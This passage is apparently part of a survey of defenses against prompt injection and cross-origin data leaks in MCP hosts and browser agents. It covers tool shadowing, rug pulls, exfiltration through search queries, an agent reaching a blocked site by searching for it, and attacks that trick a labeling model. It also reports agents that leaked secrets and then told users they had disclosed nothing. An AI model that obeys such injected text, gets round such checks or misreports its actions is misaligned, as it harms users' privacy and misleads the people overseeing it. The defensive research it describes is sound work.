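**Asking the user to approve each call** can stop the redirected email if the user sees the recipient and notices that it is wrong. Cursor's confirmation window hid part of the tool's input even in its extended view, so the user could not see the stolen SSH key. Even a complete window shows only one call at a time. In the Monzo attack, reading the balance might look harmless, and the user has to connect it with a later call to see the leak. Croce and South note that MCP only recommends these prompts, so a host can leave them out. Frequent prompts also take up the user's attention, and hosts may want to skip them for tools that change nothing. Chrome for Developers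 advises agents to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless it is clearly described or labeled as read-only. But the tool's author writes both the description and the label, so a malicious author can mark the tool as read-only.

**Fixed descriptions** protect against what Invariant Labs calls a rug pull, in which a server changes its description after the user has approved it. The host stores a hash of the approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and rejects any description that no longer matches. This doesn't stop descriptions that were malicious from the start or injections in a tool's output. It also would not have caught postmark-mcp, where the change was in the code. Fixing the package version would have protected users who already had a clean copy, but only until they chose to update. The host can fix a remote server's description but can't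 control its code. Every legitimate update also needs a new review.

**Scanning** uses a classifier to look for injected instructions in tool descriptions and outputs before the model reads them. It works well against crude attacks, such as a weather tool whose description gives rules for email. But tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions, so the classifier has to separate malicious ones from ordinary ones. Lee, Chang and colleagues tested a tool with a plausible business name whose description only warned that unformatted reports might display incorrectly. The attack succeeded in 39% of runs on average. A scanner strict enough to reject that warning would also reject a lot of honest documentation.

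**A separate model context for each server** is the most direct defense against tool shadowing. If one model instance reads only the mail server's text and another reads only the weather server's, the false rule about mail never reaches the instance that writes mail calls. But the instances still have to exchange results, and any free text they exchange can carry an injection. Restricting the weather instance's output to a temperature and a chance of rain would close that path, but many useful tasks require passing text between servers, such as summarizing a document from one and emailing the summary through another. Separate contexts also require more model calls, and they don't prevent the GitHub attack. Croce and South propose a less strict version, in which users mark certain servers as sensitive and restrict how those servers interact with others.

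**Information-flow control** restricts where data can go, even if an injection fools the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels each piece of data by how confidential it is and how far to trust its source. The labels follow the data through the agent's work, and ordinary code checks them before each tool call. FIDES can also keep an untrusted result in a variable that the main model cannot read. In the social media attack, the access keys would be labelled confidential and the stranger's post untrusted, so if the post prompted the agent to email the keys, a rule could block the email.

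*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a defense that separates planning from reading untrusted data. One model turns the user's request into a short program before receiving any untrusted data. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails or web pages when the program needs it. The program's interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before a tool call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injections in tool outputs, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense.

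That drawback is modest, but the guarantee concerns untrusted data, and tool shadowing starts earlier, when the planning model reads tool descriptions to learn which tools it can use. If the model follows an instruction in the weather server's description to send mail to the attacker, the attacker's address becomes part of the plan and could look as trustworthy as one the user typed. A host could label descriptions as untrusted too, but if the planner reads all of them together, the label would apply to every plan it writes, and a strict rule would then block nearly everything. Information-flow control therefore needs something like separate contexts, or a prior review of descriptions, to deal with tool shadowing.

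Lee, Chang and colleagues built a simple version of this control for WebMCP. They limited the data that third-party tools could receive and tied each tool name to the source that had registered it. Success rates fell to 0% in all five main attacks, although the agent still called the targeted tool in most attempts. This is good evidence that a host can prevent a leak even when the model is fooled, but it does not show how well the defense would work against an attacker who knows the rules. It is also unclear how the name rule stopped the attacker who registered first, because the rule as they describe it rejects later registrations. To block that attacker, the host would have to know in advance which source the name belonged to.

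Ordinary MCP has the same problem with identity. Before a host can label data as coming from the mail server, it has to establish which server that is. A remote server at an `https` address has an origin that the host can check. A local server is a program on the user's computer with no web address, and its name is weak evidence of identity because its author chose it. Postmark, a real email company, had not published postmark-mcp, for example. The host can instead identify a local server by a hash of its code or by its publisher's digital signature, and Croce and South recommend a signing system for this purpose.

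## Isolating browser agents by origin

A browser identifies the origin of every page it loads, so it can apply origin rules to its agent in ordinary code. It can limit which origins the agent may reach during a task, or it can let the agent visit any origin but track where its data came from and check that source before the agent writes the data into a page.

### Limiting which origins the agent may reach

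Chrome limits an agent's reach with a design called Agent Origin Sets. As Parker describes it, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. If an iframe's origin is on neither list, Chrome doesn't send the iframe to the model, so an injection in an unrelated ad never reaches the model.

The planning model, which reads pages and chooses the agent's next action, proposes origins to add. A separate gating function approves only those relevant to the user's task. The gating function receives no web content, so an attacker can't inject instructions into it directly. But the planning model may have read an injection before it proposes an origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome judges relevance and how well that judgment resists malicious input. An attacker's coupon site,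 for example, might look relevant to a shopping task.

Before the agent opens a page on a new origin, a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic checks that the origin is relevant. The Critic is a model that vets each action the planning model proposes and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, a design partly inspired by CaMeL. After a rejection, the planning model can try another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

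Chrome makes the same check when a page moves to a new origin by itself. A rule covering only the agent's own navigation command would be easy to get around. In preliminary tests reported in *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent that could not navigate directly to the forum Hacker News reached it by searching for it and clicking the result.

Data can still reach a read-only origin, because its server receives every URL the agent requests from it. Chrome therefore has a fixed rule that limits URLs written by the model to known, public ones. Chrome also classifies calls to non-web tools as reads or writes and checks that they suit the task.

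The two lists reduce the number of routes data can take between origins. If the agent can read *r* origins and write to *w* of them, each writable origin can receive data from the *r* − 1 other readable origins, so there are *w*(*r* − 1) pairs of source and sink.

| Agent's access | *r* | *w* | Open pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 logged-in sites, no limits | 20 | 20 | 380 |
| Three readable origins, one of them writable | 3 | 1 | 2 |
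| Three readable origins, all writable | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Every pair has equal weight in the count, though a leak from a bank to a public forum does more harm than one from a recipe site to a shop. Pages the user shares with the agent add to *r*.

The first version that Chrome shipped tracked only the read-writable set, as in the last row. It is unclear how much more Chrome enforces now. Gemini in Chrome still read cross-origin iframes when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it about a page in early 2026, but the origin sets may apply only when the agent carries out a task. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning its agent defenses based on real-world use. The most recent account, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), describes limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task but doesn't mention a read-only set.

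In an undated revision of the browser's open-source code, Chromium (2025), the default settings turn on origin checks for navigation, a blocklist, and a prompt before the agent visits a sensitive site. Confirmation of new origins is off by default, and tool requests can add origins implicitly. According to developers' comments in the code, a server normally validates the new origin as part of this confirmation, and a trial mode logs the result without acting on it. Google can change such settings remotely, so a particular copy of Chrome may differ from the defaults. Chrome probably restricts its agent's navigation in some way, but none of these sources shows that the read-only set has shipped.

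Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule. The browser lists the origin of every page and attachment that tools load into the chat, and counts each file as a separate origin. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. Once the list holds one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin, and once it holds two, the agent may not send any.

Web search needs special treatment under this rule because the results come from many sites and the query can leak data. Trail of Bits leaked data by having an agent search for it together with rare terms that an attacker can monitor through Google's tools for site owners. The firm would allow searches only while the list is empty.

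The rule blocks every transfer between two listed origins, but it doesn't protect what the user types into the chat, because that text has no origin. If a user mentions a home address and the agent then reads a malicious page, the agent may send the address to that page's origin.

### Tracking where the data came from

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, lets the agent visit any site and checks what it writes there. It works in four steps:

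1. **Label what the agent reads.** SOPGuard stores the text of each page the agent reads, with the page's origin as its label.
2. **Pass the labels on.** After each response, the model identifies any new data in it and the stored entries that the data came from. The new data gets the union of their labels, so an average of figures from two banks carries both banks' origins.
3. **Compare with the sink.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels. If the text isn't stored, the model works out its labels as in step 2.
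4. **Ask the user.** If any label differs from the page's origin, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows a pop-up that names the origins. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

SOPGuard has the model identify which sources it used to write new text. A simpler design would give all new text the labels of everything the agent had read. That would avoid missing labels, but after the agent had visited two sites, anything it wrote on either would trigger a warning.

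Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with labels assigned by people. They calculated a score by dividing the number of origins in both sets by the number in either set, so a perfect match scores 1. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955. GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with two to eight origins. The score doesn't distinguish missing labels from extra ones, though a missing label can let a leak through while an extra one only causes a false alarm.

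SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both with injections and in the iframe tests without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with SOPGuard, and its extra model calls add to the cost. On four benchmarks, BrowserOS scored about as well with SOPGuard as without it.

The violation rate of 0.00 depends on how Wang and colleagues count warnings. If the user refuses a transfer, the agent writes nothing, and if the user approves it, Wang and colleagues treat it as authorized. Neither counts as a violation, so the rate would still be 0.00 if users approved every warning without reading it. The result is good evidence that SOPGuard detects these leaks, but it doesn't show how many leaks users would stop.

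Wang and colleagues also don't report how often SOPGuard would interrupt someone in ordinary use. The frequency matters because people who see many warnings start approving them automatically, a problem called prompt fatigue. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which users did not reliably notice warnings or act on them, and they argue that browser security should not depend on users' attention.

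An attacker can also try to mislead the model that assigns the labels. Chrome's gating function receives no web content, but SOPGuard's labeling model reads stored page text, which may include text from the attacker's page. If that text makes the model label private data as coming from the attacker's page, the labels match and no warning appears. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on 100 test cases. Handwritten attacks barely raised the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. The attacker has to make the model both leak the data and mislabel it. If the stolen text exactly matches a stored entry, SOPGuard doesn't use the model to label it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible, including attacks on labels for intermediate results.

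As described, SOPGuard checks text that the agent types into a page. It would need a similar check on the addresses the agent opens.

A browser could instead try to detect pages that contain injections and keep the agent away from them. For each of SOPBench's five kinds of sink page, Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 pages with injections and 100 clean ones. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest error rates across the five kinds.

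| Detector | Injected pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

On GitHub pages, WebSentinel missed no injections and flagged 6% of clean pages. On Google Forms it flagged 44% of clean pages, which would make it impractical there. No detector had both a low miss rate and a low false-positive rate across all five kinds of page. Even a perfect detector would not prevent accidental transfers, since those involve no injection.

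### The recipe task under each design

In the recipe task, the user has authorized the agent to copy the ingredients to the shop's site, but not to enter the recipe account's email address in the shop's newsletter box.

| Design | Ingredients | Email address |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | allowed | allowed, unless the Critic rejects the action |
| Trail of Bits' rule | blocked | blocked |
| SOPGuard | warning | warning |

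Under the full Chrome design, the recipe site would be read-only and the shop read-writable, so data could still flow from the recipe site to the shop. The sets control where data can go but don't distinguish an ingredient from an email address. The Critic might flag a newsletter signup as unrelated to the task, but it receives only metadata, and Parker doesn't specify whether that includes the text the agent types. In the simpler first version, the recipe site would also be writable. An injection in a product review at the shop could then make the agent post the user's delivery address in the recipe site's comments.

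Trail of Bits' rule prevents the task. Once the agent has read the recipe, it may send requests only to the recipe site, so it can't open the shop. If the user adds the shop's page to the chat, the list holds two origins, so the agent can't send any requests, including the one that would put flour in the cart.

SOPGuard allows the task but interrupts it with a warning each time the agent types an ingredient into the shop's search box, because the ingredients carry the recipe site's label. If the agent searches for ten ingredients, the user could see ten pop-ups. The email address would then trigger an eleventh showing the same two origins, and a user who has just approved ten will probably approve that one too. Showing the text in the pop-up and letting the user approve the whole ingredient list once would make the warning about the email address easier to notice.

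### Hostile text and harmful actions within one site

A malicious review has the same origin as the shop that displays it, so origin checks can't separate the two. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) instead labels parts of a page by who wrote them: the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, or outsiders such as advertisers.

A model has to read the page to assign these labels, and the page may contain an injection aimed at that model. Prismata therefore reveals the page gradually. It starts at the outermost of the page's nested elements and labels each element before showing the model what is inside. A heading such as "Reviews" lets the model label a whole block as user content without reading any of the reviews. An inner element never gets more trust than the element around it.

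Prismata also checks which buttons, links and form fields the task requires. A model checks each one using only the user's task, the element itself and the elements that enclose it. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a bow tie, and a review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The model that checks the account settings button doesn't receive the review, and it marks the button as unnecessary for buying a tie. Ordinary code then removes or disables whatever the task doesn't need before the page reaches the agent.

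This works only if attackers can rarely put text in the elements around an important button. Villa and Tan examined more than 1,500 of the most visited sites and found that only 1.2% of over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content were in such elements. They estimate that Prismata's two checks together leave about 0.1% of cases exposed.

In the main tests, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's task completion rose from 4.5% to 23.0% under attack, but fell from 29.9% to 26.6% without one, or about one-ninth fewer tasks. The agent was weak to begin with, and the drop might be different for a stronger one. Prismata handles only text, not images. It doesn't stop a fake review from persuading the agent to buy a worse tie, because the agent may need to read reviews to do its job.

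An agent can also do harm within a single origin by using the site's ordinary functions. For example, an agent allowed on the code-hosting site GitLab to answer a question could also add an attacker's access key to the user's account. Rules about clicks can't easily prevent this, because the same click can do different things on different pages. ceLLMate, a system by Meng and colleagues, instead checks the browser's requests to the site. It can recognize a request to add an access key however the agent triggered it. Its rules can also depend on a request's contents, for example by allowing an Amazon order only below $50.

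To apply such rules, ceLLMate must match each request to the action it performs. Meng and colleagues expect every site to publish an "agent sitemap" with this mapping, and they expect developers or other trusted parties to supply the rules. A language model then picks the rules that fit the user's task. In the researchers' tests, current models did this with over 94% accuracy. ceLLMate blocked the injection attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and added 7.25% to 15% to response times.

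Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this approach burdens web developers and depends on correct rules. Meng and colleagues reply in effect that sites already publish similar files, such as those that guide search engine crawlers. But an agent sitemap is more work to maintain, since it has to change whenever the site's requests do, and small sites may not maintain one. Prismata needs no help from sites. ceLLMate also doesn't track data, so if the rules let the agent post a comment, the comment could contain something private from another site.

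### Choices that reveal a secret

An agent can reveal private information without typing any of it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose agent reads a trade union's member list and later registers the user for a community event. The event site lets people register through one of several organizations, including the union, or without one. If the agent picks the union, the site learns that the user is connected to the union.

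Shahriar and colleagues tested this with 100 tasks covering 20 types of secret, such as the user's occupation, subscription tier or bank. In each task, the agent first did something on one site that exposed it to the secret. It then went to a second site, which offered one option for each possible value of the secret and at least one general option that revealed nothing. Every option completed the task. Neither site contained an injection, and the user had told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details.

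An agent might pick the matching option by chance or because it comes first on the page. To rule this out, the researchers varied the secret, shuffled the options and tested agents that had never seen the secret on only the second step. They ran 9,760 sessions with six models.

In the 7,630 sessions where the agent had visited the first site, it picked the option matching the secret 61.1% of the time. When the secret was something else, it picked any given option 1.2% of the time. Agents that had not visited the first site chose a general option in 87.2% of sessions, compared with 31.2% for those that had. These differences are strong evidence that the secret influenced the choice.

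The agents often seemed to know that the information was private. In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent noted in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, but still leaked the secret in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. One agent opened the help guide for the user's subscription plan, then said it had used the plan's name only "internally to pick the correct guide to open."

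Leaks were much rarer when the secret was where the user held an account. The user's bank and health provider almost never leaked, perhaps because connecting an account looks more like disclosure than opening a help page. In at least one scenario, the user also asked for personally relevant resources, which gave the agent a reason to use the secret despite the privacy instruction. The websites were simple imitations, so rates on real sites may differ.

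This leak meets the definition of a cross-origin violation, because information passes from one site to another against the user's instructions. Agent Origin Sets would allow it, since both sites are relevant to the user's request. SOPGuard would miss it, because it checks the text an agent types, and here the agent only clicks. Trail of Bits' rule would stop it, but only by keeping the agent from using the second site at all.

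Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents prefer general options and carry less information between tasks. Their results give some support to carrying less. Agents recorded the secret in memory in 93.3% of sessions when the first task required it, and in 25.5% when it did not. Agents that recorded the secret leaked it more than 80% of the time in both cases. Clearing the memory between sites would prevent leaks through memory but make the recipe task impossible, so an agent would have to keep the ingredients and forget the rest of the account.
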